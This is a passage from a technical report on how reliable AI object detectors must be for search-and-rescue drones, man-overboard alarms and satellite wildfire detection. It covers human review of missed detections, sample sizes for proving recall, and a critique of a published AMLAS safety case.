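*AegisBench* makes the strongest case against relying on human review, because most of the detectors' errors in bad conditions were not visible to a reviewer. Vinaykumar and Kamasani checked whether boxes drifted off people as image quality fell. On SARD, YOLOv11's recall fell from 89% to zero, but wherever it still found people, its boxes overlapped their original positions by at least 78% on average. The boxes stayed in place until they vanished, so an operator would have seen no gradual decline. Spatial blur on HERIDAL was an exception, where the few remaining boxes did drift.

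They conclude that an operator watching a night flight cannot tell whether the hillside is empty or the detector has stopped working. They inferred this without testing human reviewers. The inference is convincing for someone who sees only the detector's marks. A pilot watching the live picture can see that it is dark, but may not realise that a detector can fail in dim light even when people are still visible.

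For some searches, a team could have people examine every image, whether or not the detector marked it. Croatian mountain rescuers produce more than 2,000 images per search day and share them among people at the base, at home and in the field. At 29 seconds per image, eight people could review 2,000 images in about two hours, but one person would need about 150 hours to review the 18,759 images from the Wu-Murad search. Full review gives a team a chance to find people the detector failed to mark, but participants in the Herzegovina experiment still missed a third of the people in the images when they worked without marks. Extra time didn't reliably help, and some participants who worked slowly found less than 20% of the people.

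Checking a random sample of the unmarked frames takes less work than checking them all, but it catches few errors. Suppose a person appears in four of 10,000 frames and the detector misses them in all four. A reviewer who checks 500 random frames, and spots the person in 66% of the frames that show them, has a 13% chance of finding them. The reviewer also learns little about the detector, because 81% of such samples would contain no frame showing the person. Murphy and Manzini recommend that neighbouring frames overlap by 60%. With that overlap, checking every second frame along the flight path is better, because it halves the work and still covers all the ground.

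People known to be in the images provide a much clearer test. Ground teams sometimes appear in search images anyway, as Manzini and Murphy found in the Wu-Murad search. If five rescuers are plainly visible and the detector marks none of them, something is wrong, since a detector with 75% recall would miss all five about once in 1,000 trials. Finding all five would be weaker evidence that the detector works, because a detector with 55% recall would do so 5% of the time, and rescuers in bright jackets are easier to see than most missing people.

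People checking the output can also watch for an unusually low number of marks. YOLOv11 raised about 0.4 false alarms per image on unaltered HERIDAL images, so 100 similar images should produce about 40. If they produce none, the detector may have stopped working. This check would catch a general failure but not a single missed person, and it would need testing because false alarm rates vary so much between places.

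Vinaykumar and Kamasani recommend warning operators about conditions in which the detector doesn't work. A sensor on the drone can measure the light cheaply, and the software can then display a warning that an empty result is meaningless, so the coordinator would treat the area as unsearched. The wording of the warning may matter, because *The message matters* found that changing the computer's messages to people searching mammograms affected how many rare cancers they detected. "No reliable search in this light" would be safer than "no people found".

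Warnings work only for problems that someone has already measured. Darkness is easy to detect, but the visible haze in an image is a poor guide to how much recall has fallen. No sensor can warn the team when the detector misses a person in a grey jacket in clear daylight.

### Which errors people should handle

The evidence supports using people to reject false alarms, as long as there are few enough to check carefully. A trained reviewer can remove most of them with little effort, and a closer look with the drone can settle doubtful cases before a ground team sets out. Gotovac and colleagues found that qualified search experts performed much better than average team members, so training matters. Planners should still allow for reviewers rejecting some correct marks.

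A person who only checks the detector's marks won't catch what it failed to mark. To catch those misses, someone has to search the unmarked pictures, preferably a different reviewer who cannot see the marks. In the Herzegovina experiment, 44% of participants without marks found the person whom the detector had missed. Two such reviewers working separately would have a 69% chance that at least one of them found that person, compared with 34% for two reviewers who could see the marks. The detector, in turn, marked another person whom only 12% of participants found unaided.

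This division of work takes more time, so it makes sense to start with the areas where the missing person is most likely to be. The division hasn't been tested on a real search, and the case for hiding the marks relies heavily on one experiment. If nobody can search the unmarked pictures, the coordinator should assign the flight a lower probability of detection instead of assuming that the reviewer would have noticed a miss.

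People cannot examine the millions of pictures that fire camera networks take each day. Dispatchers can reject false alarms, but they have to learn of the fires the detector misses from other sources, such as emergency calls, staffed lookouts and satellites.

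## How reliable must a detector be, and how could that be shown?

Because reviewers catch so few of the targets a detector fails to mark, a team has to decide in advance how many such misses it can accept. Whether a recall of 60% is very helpful or dangerous depends on how well people searched before they had the detector and on what they do when it marks nothing.

### Three ways to set a requirement

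An agency can require the detector to perform as well as the service it replaces. European aviation rules apply the same principle to drones, which should be no more dangerous to uninvolved people than manned aircraft. Operators of riskier flights can assess this danger with a method called SORA. *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025), from the European Union's aviation safety agency, EASA, sets the limit at one death on the ground per million flight hours.

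To apply this to rescue work, an agency needs to know how well people search without a detector, and few have measured it. In one experiment that did, SAVIOUR in Norway, drone crews found 93% of the volunteers in open pasture and 73% in dense spruce, so a detector that did the spotting for them would have to match a different rate in each. For fire cameras, the standard depends on which service the agency compares them with. A tower observer in the 2010 Australian trial saw all six research fires in forest fuels, but lookouts across New South Wales made less than 1% of fire reports.

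Another way is to start from the harm an error causes. Analysts estimate how often a miss would lead to a death, choose a limit on deaths, and work back to a limit on misses. This works even if the detector replaces nothing, but somebody still has to choose the limit on deaths. In 2024, EASA consulted on failure limits for higher-risk drones, and several commenters called them arbitrary and overly conservative compared with those for manned aviation. The agency replied that the limits follow from SORA's targets.

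The least demanding standard is that a search with the detector beats a search without it. Cruise ships show how low this standard can be. Rescuers saved 48 people in 212 overboard incidents between 2009 and 2019, according to a letter from four members of Congress published by the U.S. Senate (2023). That is 23%, although the letter gives 28%, close to the figure that Angelis and Boukas cite. Suppose a detector detects half of all falls at once, and 60% of the people in those cases survive because the ship turns back immediately. If survival in the other half stays at 23%, overall survival rises to 41%, which would make the detector well worth installing even though it misses half of all falls.

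However, comparing whole searches takes a large trial. The 2018 experiment in Ireland and Wales included 50 searches, too few to show whether the difference between the 77% success rate with drones and the 85% without them was more than chance. To have an 80% chance of confirming a difference of that size, researchers would need about 370 searches with drones and 370 without.

### What people do when the detector marks nothing

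If people examine every picture first and then look at the detector's marks, almost any recall helps. Participants in the Herzegovina experiment found 66% of the people when they searched without marks, and they accepted about 84% of correct marks. A detector with a recall of only 30% would raise their total to about 75%, assuming it marks the people they overlooked as often as the others. The detector then mainly needs to produce few enough false alarms that checking them doesn't take more time than the extra finds are worth.

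A detector that decides which pictures reviewers see has to do much better. Reviewers never open the unmarked pictures, so the share of people found is the detector's recall multiplied by 84%. To match the 66% that reviewers find unaided, recall must be at least 79%. But the 66% figure assumes that reviewers have time to examine every picture. If they could examine only a third of them, they would find about 22% of the people, and a detector with a recall of 26% would do as well.

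The strictest requirement applies when a coordinator uses an empty result to close an area. What matters then is the probability of detection, not recall alone. Let p be the chance that the person is in the area before the flight, and t the chance at which the coordinator is willing to stop searching there. Rearranging Bayes' rule gives the smallest probability of detection that would justify closing the area:

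d = (p − t) / (p(1 − t))

| Chance that the person is there before the flight | d needed to reach 5% | d needed to reach 2% | d needed to reach 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 92% | 97% | 98% |
| 20% | 79% | 92% | 96% |
| 10% | 53% | 82% | 91% |

The most promising areas are therefore the hardest to close. In some places no detector is good enough. In the earlier example, where trees hide half of the photographed ground, even perfect recall would give a d of only 45%. A sensible requirement would forbid closing such an area based on a drone flight, whatever the detector's test scores.

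### Why an aviation analysis rates a missed person as "Minor"

*A Safety-Driven Architectural Framework for Fail-Operational Drone Swarms in Critical Missions* (Giacomossi, Yigit and colleagues, August 2026) bases its requirements on harm, but counts harm differently from a rescue service. Researchers at Mälardalen University in Sweden designed a group of search drones that divide the work among themselves and fly beyond the pilot's sight over a thinly populated area. The design exists only on paper, with no flight tests so far. Using civil aviation methods, the researchers listed what could go wrong and gave each event a severity and a maximum acceptable rate.

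| Event | Severity | Maximum rate per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Several drones collide with each other or the ground | Catastrophic | 1 in a billion |
| An outsider takes control of the drones | Catastrophic | 1 in a billion |
| One drone crashes out of control | Hazardous | 1 in 10 million |
| The control link fails | Major | 1 in 100,000 |
| The drones fail to detect the person they are looking for | Minor | 1 in 1,000 |

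The severity also determines how rigorously engineers must develop and check each part. Aviation uses levels from A, the strictest, to E, which requires no structured process. Giacomossi and colleagues assigned level B to the monitor that keeps each drone flying safely and level D, the lowest they used, to target detection.

They accept that a crash in a thinly populated area poses little immediate danger to people on the ground, but still rate it "Hazardous" because an out-of-control drone could leave its permitted zone, enter the airspace of other aircraft or hit the rest of the group.

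A missed person gets a low rating because aviation safety rules are meant to protect people from the aircraft, not the people it is searching for. Under EASA's *Means of Compliance with Light-UAS.2510* (2024), which covers medium-risk drones like these, a minor failure is one that does not significantly reduce the safety of the drone system and leaves its crew with tasks well within their abilities. Overlooking a hiker fits this definition because the drone still flies normally. Only failures that lead to loss of control need detailed assessment under the guidance, so a missed person does not. SORA counts deaths among people outside the operation, on the ground and in the air, typically caused by a falling drone.

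A reasonable argument for this approach is that a bystander has not agreed to any risk and gains nothing from the flight, while the missing person was in danger before the drone took off. The ranking also makes it possible to use a learned detector, since engineers don't know how to develop a large neural network to the standard required of a flight computer. The swarm design treats the network's output as untrusted and relies on a simpler monitor to block unsafe commands.

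A rescue service might still reject the ranking, because an overlooked person can end up worse off than if the drone had never flown. In the earlier wooded valley example, a flight with an overstated probability of detection lowered the chance of finding the person within six ground searches from 74% to 54%. Over 100 such flights, that leaves 20 more people unfound. If two of them die from the delay and each flight lasts half an hour, the flights cause one death per 25 flight hours, which is 40,000 times SORA's limit for people on the ground. These figures are invented, but they would have to be wrong by a factor of thousands for crashes to be a greater risk than misses.

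EASA lets national authorities consider kinds of harm beyond those in SORA. A rescue service could therefore keep the aviation table for the aircraft and draw up a second one for the search. In that second table, a miss would be minor if people also examined the pictures, but could be catastrophic if it led the coordinator to stop searching the area.

The limit for missed targets is also much harder to meet than its "Minor" label implies. Suppose each flight lasts half an hour and the missing person is in the searched area on one flight in five. In 1,000 hours the drones make 2,000 flights, 400 of them over the person. One miss in 1,000 hours is then one miss in 400, which requires a probability of detection of 99.75%, far higher than any published drone search has achieved. Giacomossi and colleagues do not calculate whether their design would meet this limit. Their safeguard against missed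 targets is to reassign a drone's search area if the drone develops a fault, which does not help when a working drone flies over someone and the network fails to mark them.

Their limit for crashes is also disputable. EASA expects technical faults to cause a loss of control about once in 100,000 flight hours for this class of drone, which is 100 times looser than their limit. For all causes together, it expects one loss of control in 10,000 hours, and at most one in 100 of those to kill somebody. Multiplying the two figures gives SORA's limit of one death per million hours. The guidance does not cover AI, so it has no equivalent calculation for a detector.

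### A published requirement for people falling overboard

Ship operators already have a standard, ISO 21195 (ISO's *Ships and marine technology*, 2020), for life-saving systems that watch the sides of a ship and raise an alarm when somebody falls overboard. In IASARC's *Disney Overboard Case and Man Overboard Detection Technology*, a veteran US Coast Guard search coordinator gives its main limits as at least a 95% probability of detection and at most one false alarm per day. Travel Weekly Asia's *Man overboard on cruise ships* gives the same figures and reports that the cruise industry, equipment makers and regulators spent four years drawing up the standard.

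These numbers apply to tests that makers run with a manikin, in waves of up to 2.5 m, without rain or snow, and at ship speeds of up to 25 knots. The system must cover the whole edge of the ship and detect anyone taller than 1.466 m, so it need not detect a small child. ISO warns that the system may perform worse outside these conditions and that nobody can currently say how much worse. An operator on board must review every alarm and record the cause of each false one.

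A crew might use such a system in two ways. The bridge can turn the ship back when an alarm sounds, and for that purpose even a mediocre detector is better than waiting hours for a relative to report someone missing. But the crew may also check the alarm log after a passenger disappears. If there was an even chance that the passenger fell overboard before the crew checked, an empty log lowers it to about 5% with a detector that catches 95% of falls, but only to 33% with one that catches half. In the second case, a captain who searched only the cabins would often be making a fatal mistake. The standard requires playback of the recordings, so the crew can check for a fall that raised no alarm.

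Detectors for other tasks have different requirements. In *Certified ML Object Detection for Surveillance Missions*, Belcaid, Bonnafous and colleagues (2024) describe a ground camera that looks for drones entering a protected site. They require at least 80% detection in the farthest of three zones and 90% in the two nearer ones, and appear to cap both misses and false alarms at 20%. In the farthest zone, the system must deliver each result within 50 milliseconds.

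Neither set of limits would suit a mountain search. An approaching drone stays in view for many frames, so a camera that misses it in one frame can still detect it in a later one, while a person falling past a ship's sensors is in view for only a second or two. The 50-millisecond limit matters when someone has to intercept the approaching drone, but a rescue drone at 100 m can take a full second to process each frame.

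### How many targets a test needs

A detector that finds all ten people in a trial has not shown a recall of 100%, because one that misses every tenth person would do the same in 35% of such trials. If the true recall is R, the chance of finding all of n independent targets is Rⁿ. To show a recall of at least R with 95% confidence, the test must be large enough that a detector no better than R would pass at most 5% of the time:

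n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(R)

For 95% recall, n is 59. For 99%, it is 299. Each miss makes the required test larger.

| Recall to be shown, with 95% confidence | Targets needed with no miss | With one miss | With two misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 14 | 22 | 30 |
| 90% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

The smallest test is rarely the best choice, because good detectors often fail it. A detector with a true recall of 97% has only a 17% chance of finding all 59 targets, and one with a recall of 99% has a 55% chance. A team that expects a few misses should plan a larger test and fix the number of targets beforehand. If it keeps adding targets until the result looks good, or changes the threshold after seeing the misses, the 95% confidence no longer holds.

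The same calculation shows how much existing trials can prove. COTS Journal's *MARSS completes ISO 21195 Phase 3 testing for MOBtronic man-overboard detection system*, a company announcement, reports that the system missed none of more than 100 test launches from a working ship. The other two rows use the SARUAV test flights in Poland and the Austrian forest experiments.

| Trial | Targets found | Observed recall | Lowest recall compatible with the result, at 95% confidence |
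|---|---|---|---|
| MARSS, launches from a ship | 100 of 100 | 100% | 97% |
| SARUAV, people marked in at least one photograph | 67 of 70 | 96% | 89% |
| Austrian drone, people hidden in forest | 38 of 42 | 90% | 80% |

All three figures assume independent targets. If that holds, the MARSS trial is large enough to support the standard's 95%. MARSS's rival Zelim reports 97% detection over 90 days on a cruise ship, but its announcement, *Zelim's ZOE Becomes First Fully Certified Man-Overboard Detection System* (The Maritime Executive, 2026), doesn't give the number of launches. If there were 100 launches and three misses, the true recall could be as low as 92%. Zelim would need more than 300 launches to show 95% recall with an observed rate of 97%. The ship classification society Lloyd's Register still certified the system, so certification to a 95% standard need not mean 95% confidence that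 recall is at least 95%.

Measuring the false alarm rate requires a long test rather than many targets. MARSS counted an average of 0.45 false alarms a day over more than 90 days, or about 41 in all. If they occurred independently, the true rate is very probably below 0.6 a day. But birds and cleaning work caused some of them, so a ship on another route or with another cleaning schedule might have more.

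### Why 300 frames are not 300 targets

Repeated frames of one person provide less evidence of a detector's reliability than frames of different people. Suppose a drone films ten volunteers for 30 frames each, and the detector marks the person in all 300 frames. Each volunteer's frames show the same clothes, pose and bush, so the detector will tend to mark all of them or none. If each volunteer's frames are completely alike, the test has only ten targets, and a perfect score shows that recall is at least 74%, rather than the 99% the table gives for 300 separate targets.

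Most frames fall somewhere between identical and independent. Statisticians often estimate how many independent targets a sample is worth with the formula

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where n is the number of frames, m is the number of frames per person, and ρ measures how alike the results for one person are, from 0 for independent to 1 for identical. With a ρ of 0.5, the 300 frames are worth about 19 independent targets. Filming each volunteer for another minute would hardly change that number, but recruiting ten more volunteers would double it.

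Belcaid and colleagues make the same point about their surveillance camera, counting several images of one drone's approach as one intrusion. Because filming many separate approaches is expensive, they made new images by moving drones around the picture and changing the background and brightness. These images can help in training, but they do not add independent targets to a test. Belcaid and colleagues describe dividing the images into training and test sets after making the altered copies. Unless they kept all copies of a picture in the same set, the detector may have trained on altered versions of its test images.

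People at one site also share terrain, light and weather, so 59 volunteers in one meadow on one afternoon can show only that the detector works in that meadow. In a test of whether it works at new places, each held-out location counts as one trial. Suppose a site passes when the detector meets its recall and false alarm limits there. Showing that at least 95% of sites would pass takes 59 sites without a failure. Passing at all 15 HERIDAL locations that Venkat and Anjali used would show only that at least 82% would. A rescue service that works in one valley system doesn't need that much variety, but it needs test sites that resemble its own ground at different times of day and year.

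### Frames, people and missions

A detector that finds 37% of people in each frame will find 99% of them over ten frames if its misses are independent from frame to frame, as *An Efficient Method for Evaluating the Feasibility of Spaceborne SAR* (2025) calculates for radar satellites that look for ships. But if it finds the same 37% in every frame, extra frames add nothing. To tell the two cases apart, testers have to record which frames show the same person.

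Repeated looks also increase false alarms. If the software has a 1% chance of marking a rock in each frame, it has almost a 10% chance of marking it at least once in ten frames. The software can require two marks in the same place instead of one. If detections are independent between frames, that lowers the share of people found from 99% to 93% and the chance of a false alarm from the rock to 0.4%. A test must therefore use the same rule for combining frames as the real search will.

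Recall per mission also depends on whether the drone photographs the person at all. Marques, Escribano Macias and Angeloudis (2023), in *Probabilistic Planning for Maritime Search and Rescue*, choose a drone's search height based on the success of the whole mission, not on the detector's accuracy alone. Mission recall also depends on how many people must be found. If each member of a party of four has an independent 90% chance of detection, the chance of finding all four is 66%, while the chance of finding at least one is 99.99%. Finding one is enough if the party stayed together, but not if a flood scattered them.

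False alarms are also best counted per unit of area, since a total means little without the size of the region searched. *Satellite mapping reveals extensive industrial activity at sea* does this for false detections of ships, and puts the upper limit at 5.4 per 10,000 square kilometres. In the Cergowa search, SARUAV raised up to 78 false alarms in 782 images covering 90 hectares, which is up to 0.1 per image or 87 per square kilometre. The rate per square kilometre gives a coordinator a better idea of the work ahead, because the number of images depends on how much they overlap.

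A rescue service could set its requirement per missing person, since it counts success that way. It could collect the evidence by rechecking its old images whenever somebody is found. The Norwegian Red Cross took part in 406 land searches in 2025. If drones photographed the missing person in one out of six searches, one year would yield more than the 59 cases needed to show 95% recall if the detector misses nobody.

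## What does a worked safety case for a wildfire detector show?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. It sets out the requirement, the tests and the reasoning that connects them, so that other people can check all three. These checks matter because even a large test proves little if the requirement is wrong or the test images differ from those the detector will process in use. Engineers already write safety cases for nuclear plants, railways, aircraft and weapons.

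*Creating a Safety Assurance Case for a Machine Learned Satellite-Based Wildfire Detection* (Hawkins, Picardi and colleagues, 2023) presents a safety case for a machine-learned detector that would look for wildfires from orbit. Two of the four authors work at the University of York and two at Craft Prospect, a Glasgow space company. They describe the case as the first fully developed one for a machine-learned component. The detector had not flown when they published, but they give enough detail for a reader to check much of the argument.

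### How the argument is laid out

A safety case starts with a broad claim and splits it into narrower ones until evidence can support each one directly. Hawkins and colleagues draw this as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), where a goal is a claim, a strategy is the reasoning that splits it, and a solution is a piece of evidence. Other symbols record the setting in which a claim holds and the assumptions behind it. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar notation with only claims, arguments and evidence.

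The top claim in the wildfire case is that the detector meets its safety requirements in the defined setting. A lower-level claim is that the verification was independent of the development, and the evidence is that another organisation collected the verification images. The case also includes the assumption that engineers have identified the right requirements for the whole system. If they have not, the detector could meet every requirement and still be unsafe.

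Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) shows which evidence supports each claim, but not how strong that evidence is. For example, the claim that the training data are balanced rests on a review that found "a good balance" of features and locations but gave no counts.

Hawkins and colleagues built the case with AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a six-stage method from the University of York. Each stage produces one branch of the argument and the evidence for it. Developers are meant to follow AMLAS while they build the detector, and they may have to return to an earlier stage if a later one fails.

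| AMLAS stage | Question | Work on the wildfire detector |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | What must the detector do, and where? | Two hazards, with Oregon as the setting |
| 2. Requirements | What must the model achieve? | Limits on position errors, misses and false alerts |
| 3. Data | Are the images good enough? | Satellite images of South America from 2018 |
| 4. Learning | Does the model pass the developers' tests? | 1,000 labelled image tiles |
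| 5. Verification | Does it pass an independent team's tests? | Images from five other regions |
| 6. Deployment | Does it work inside the system? | Simulated satellite passes over Oregon |

### Why the detector would run on the satellite

A small satellite can take pictures much faster than it can send them to the ground. In Hawkins and colleagues' example, a picture is 20.4 MB and a text alert is 5 KB. The satellite can send 30 pictures during an eight-minute pass over a ground station, or 30 alerts in 0.12 seconds. With a detector on board, it can therefore send the alerts first and the pictures later.

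The plan uses eight CubeSats, small satellites that each circle the Earth every 94 minutes. The detector is a U-Net, a neural network that classifies each pixel as fire or not fire. It processes one picture every five seconds, cut into tiles of 48 by 48 pixels. The satellite sends down the location of any fire and the time of detection.

The network cannot distinguish a wildfire from other intense heat that needs no emergency response. The developers therefore added a compressed picture to each alert so that an expert on the ground can check it, according to the University of York's *Implementing requirements using machine learning (ML)*. The expert can catch false alerts this way, but not fires that the network misses.

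### From two hazards to limits on the model

Hawkins and colleagues start from two hazards. Emergency services might miss a real fire, or respond to one that does not exist, leaving fewer crews for real fires. Frequent false alerts could also lead operators to ignore the system or switch it off. The table shows how these hazards become requirements on the whole service, then on the model and its data. The last two rows use FIRMS, NASA's public fire map, as the standard.

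| Whole service | Model | Data |
|---|---|---|
| Locate a fire within 200 m | Mark nothing 6 pixels (180 m) or more outside the real fire | Labels extend at most 6 pixels outside the real fire |
| Warn within 3 hours of the fire's start | No requirement | No requirement |
| Find 95% of the fires in the satellite's images | Find 95% of real fires above a set intensity | Every fire labelled, in all the listed conditions |
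| Raise no more false alerts than FIRMS | Report fire in at most 52 fire-free frames a month | Images without fires included |

A model can meet the position limits and still place an alert more than 200 m from the fire. Tests compare the model's output with the labels, which may themselves extend six pixels (180 m) beyond the fire. If the model's error and the labelling error both reach their limits in the same direction, an alert could be about 360 m from the fire. Even with perfect labels, a model error of 180 m would leave only 20 m for errors in the satellite's position and aim.

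The three-hour limit places no requirement on the model because meeting it depends mainly on how often a satellite passes and how quickly it can send an alert. Hawkins and colleagues leave the limit to the safety case for the whole system, which they do not present. That is reasonable, but it means they do not examine a serious doubt about whether the satellites could photograph Oregon often enough to meet the limit. Each picture covers 32.5 by 19.6 km, and Oregon is about 600 km wide. By a rough calculation, eight satellites looking straight down would take about a week to photograph the whole state once in daylight. They can turn towards a chosen spot, but somebody would have to know where to point them.

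The data requirements are also hard to meet. The images must cover 1,800 combinations of five land types, three fire sizes, two intensities, five levels of cloud, three times of day and four seasons. Hawkins and colleagues report that they gathered varied samples, but they don't say how many combinations they covered.

The images cannot properly cover the listed times of day (7 to 9 a.m., noon to 2 p.m. and 4 to 6 p.m.) because they come from Landsat 8, a satellite that passes over in mid-morning. Its daytime images cannot show how the detector performs in late afternoon, when the ground is warmer and fires often burn more strongly.

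### Which fires the case leaves out

The safety case explicitly excludes deserts, the sea, fires at night, fires smaller than 30 by 30 m, and fires below a set intensity. These limits matter for early warning.

Night is probably the most serious omission, because a fire can burn unnoticed for hours after dark. A fire that starts at 8 p.m. would fall outside this safety case until 7 a.m., eight hours past the three-hour limit.

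The size limit matters less for a fast fire. A fire that spreads outwards at 3 metres per minute is 30 m across after five minutes. But a smouldering fire might stay smaller than that for hours, and it might also be too cool to be in scope. The fire near Auburn that Californian crews stopped at 30 by 30 feet never grew large enough to be in scope.

The intensity limit comes from an older fixed rule for finding fires in Landsat images, and the 95% target applies only to fires that satisfy it. Similar fixed rules also produced the labels for the training images, so the network mainly learned to reproduce the output of existing software. The network may suit a small satellite because it uses three wavelength bands, while the labelling software uses seven. But Hawkins and colleagues do not compare the network with a fixed rule running on board, so the safety case does not show that a learned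 detector was needed.

The list of land types also includes the temperate rainforest near Oregon's coast but omits the dry pine forest and sagebrush country where many of the state's large fires burn. The training images came mainly from Chile and Argentina, and all from one year. Fires there may look similar from orbit to those in Oregon, but this needs testing on labelled Oregon images. The developers had only unlabelled ones, which they checked by eye.

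### What the developers' own test showed

The developers tested the finished model on 1,000 labelled tiles from the same image collection as the training data. They counted eight misses and no false alerts, and concluded that the model found 99.2% of visible fires.

That figure divides the eight misses by all 1,000 tiles, including any that showed no fire. Recall depends only on the tiles with fire, and Hawkins and colleagues don't say how many there were. Recall per tile would be 98.4% if 500 tiles showed fire, but 92%, below the required 95%, if only 100 did. The model meets the requirement on this test only if at least 160 tiles showed fire. The published result doesn't establish that, though it is plausible because the developers deliberately included extra fire images in their data.

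The absence of recorded false alerts is weak evidence because the scoring rule ignores small ones. It counts a false alert only when the model's fire-free area and the labelled fire-free area overlap by less than 99%. A tile has 2,304 pixels, so on an empty tile the model could wrongly mark 23 pixels, or about 2 hectares, and the rule would not count a false alert. The smallest fires in scope cover a single pixel, so the rule would also ignore a false mark of that size.

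According to the University of York page, software generated the labels, and some tiles labelled as fire probably show none. If the model makes the same mistake as the labelling software, the test counts the model's answer as correct. Verification and simulation later revealed false alerts that this test had missed.

The test is also too small to support the monthly limit. Even if all 1,000 tiles had been empty, finding no false alerts would be compatible with a true rate of 3 per 1,000. A full picture contains about 1,400 tiles, so at that rate nearly every picture would produce at least one false alert. The satellites would reach the monthly limit of 52 in under five minutes of imaging. The true rate may be far lower, but showing this would take a much larger test.

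### What an independent team found

For the verification stage, a team from another organisation chose new Landsat images to expose weaknesses in the detector. The images came from New Zealand, North Dakota, the Greater Tokyo area, southern New England and the Canadian prairies, one region for each land type. The developers did not know which images contained fires.

The model failed on every urban image, producing many false detections in each. Its developers had included urban land in its scope, and their own test had not revealed the problem. Hawkins and colleagues conclude that the model is unsuitable for urban areas and that the safety case should record this limit on the model's use.

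Even with the limit recorded, the satellites would still photograph Portland and Oregon's other towns, so the service would need to suppress alerts there or have someone check them. Suppressing them could hide a wildfire at the edge of a town, where it threatens the most people. The safety case does not specify how the service would draw the boundary around each town.

The model failed on one of the other images, where its marks did not line up with the fire. Hawkins and colleagues had not found the cause.

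The verification images also included no fires between 30 and 90 m across, although the scope divides these fires into two classes and they matter most for early warning. The team chose only fires that were under 30 m long, which are out of scope, or over 100 m. It also used FIRMS to find places with known fires, so its images may under-represent fires that FIRMS tends to miss.

### How the simulated flight was judged

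For the deployment stage, the developers ran the model on Landsat images of Oregon in a simulation that included real hardware. They had planned to compare its detections with those from FIRMS, but the two sets of satellites passed over at different times, and a fire can change or go out between passes. So they judged the results by eye, using a display in which burning pixels look bright blue.

Many pixels were ambiguous, so they counted the errors under three rules. Under the generous rule, small, isolated patches of bright or medium blue count as real fires, and unmarked pixels of a duller blue don't count as misses. Under the moderate rule, some duller unmarked pixels may count as misses, and small bright patches in built-up places count as false alerts. Under the critical rule, even very dark blue can count as a missed fire, and small, isolated patches of medium blue may count as false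 alerts.

The model made 921 separate detections. Hawkins and colleagues say they calculated the false alert percentage by dividing the number of false alerts by 921. The last column of the table uses that formula.

| Rule | Missed fires | False alerts | False alerts, published | False alerts, recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generous | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Moderate | 4 | 27 | 2.85% | 2.93% |
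| Critical | 7 | 96 | 9.44% | 10.42% |

The published percentages fit only if the formulas for misses and false alerts were swapped. Dividing 96 by the sum of 921 and 96 gives 9.44%, but the paper describes that kind of calculation for misses. Under the critical rule, the published miss rate is 0.76%, while the stated formula gives 0.75%. The mistake is small and does not affect whether the model meets the 95% target.

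The false alert limit is harder to assess because the counts come from a set of simulated passes, and Hawkins and colleagues do not say how many days of normal operation those passes represent. They say the model met the limit of 52 a month under the generous and moderate rules and "marginally missed" it under the critical rule, but the critical rule count was 96, almost twice the limit. Even 27 false alerts would be acceptable only if the passes represented a long enough period. Over a month, 27 would be within the limit, but over a week it would equal about 116 a month, more than twice the limit.

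The range from 0 to 96 also shows that the images were not enough to tell which detections were right. The result under the generous rule is zero partly because doubtful patches count as fires. A better test would use fires whose place and time are known from another source, such as planned burns lit as the satellite passes.

### Is FIRMS a fair yardstick?

Hawkins and colleagues set their acceptable error rates to match those of FIRMS, a service that fire agencies already use. Lee and colleagues, writing mainly about generative AI, warn that matching an existing system is a weaker argument for safety when nobody has formally certified that system. FIRMS is widely used, but its error rates are not necessarily safe for every purpose, and they are hard to apply to a different detector.

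The 95% target comes from a reported FIRMS miss rate of 5%. That rate applies to very large fires and to MODIS, an older instrument with pixels 1 km wide. In a worldwide comparison with sharper images, MODIS missed about 5% of pixels that contained more than 250 squares with fire, each 30 m wide. Across fires of every size, it missed 86%. The newer VIIRS instrument has finer pixels and software that NASA tuned for small fires, so the MODIS figures do not describe all of FIRMS.

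A detector that found 95% of fires as small as 30 m across would therefore far outperform MODIS. That may be a good target, but the goal of matching FIRMS does not justify choosing 95% over 80% or 99%.

The false alert limit has the opposite problem. FIRMS produces about 52 false alerts a month across the whole United States, out of about 5,000 detections. Hawkins and colleagues use the same number as the limit for Oregon alone. Oregon covers about 3% of the contiguous United States, so its share by area would be fewer than two a month. Even if the state had 10% of the country's false alerts, it would have about five a month, and a limit of 52 would allow ten times as many.

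FIRMS may also count false alerts differently. When a user asked about false detections at an open-pit mine in Arizona, NASA (2026) replied that they were not false because they came from real heat at a copper smelter on the site. An alert from a smelter would still send a fire crew on a wasted trip. FIRMS keeps a list of such permanent heat sources, and the planned service could screen its alerts against a similar list. Sunlight reflected from solar panels and metal roofs can also cause detections where there is no fire or unusual heat, according to NASA (2025).

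Users can also change the balance of errors themselves by filtering on the confidence value that FIRMS gives each detection. NASA (2026) says some users find this value helpful for excluding false detections, although its meaning may vary between regions. Anyone making a fair comparison therefore has to state which FIRMS detections they include.

FIRMS has also become faster since the developers planned their system. Hawkins and colleagues calculated that a FIRMS alert could take about 51 hours, with two days until the next satellite pass and three hours of processing. According to NASA, by January 2026 five instruments together observed most latitudes outside the polar regions 8 to 10 times a day. NASA's *Wildfire Detection in the US and Canada Within a Minute* reports that ground stations can now deliver detections within 60 seconds of observation over the continental United States. Processing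 on the satellite would save little time there, though it could still help in places without such stations.

### What the safety case achieved

The case does not establish that the detector is safe to use in Oregon, because the false alert rate is unknown and nobody has tested the model on labelled images of Oregon's fires. But the independent tests were useful because they found the urban failure before launch, when the developers could still change the model or restrict its use. After launch, they could send new network weights to the satellite but could not easily change its camera or computer.

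It also made the argument open to criticism, because each doubt raised here comes from comparing a stated requirement with a stated test. Most of the fire camera systems described earlier cannot be checked this way because their operators have not published a list of missed fires or a false alert limit.

*Assuring the use of AI in wildfire management* (Hawkins, 2023) says that the hardest parts of such assurance work are specifying the right requirements and showing that the data are good enough. The wildfire case supports this, since its most serious weaknesses are in the borrowed FIRMS limits and the choice of images, and a more accurate network would fix neither.

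### How AMLAS has developed since

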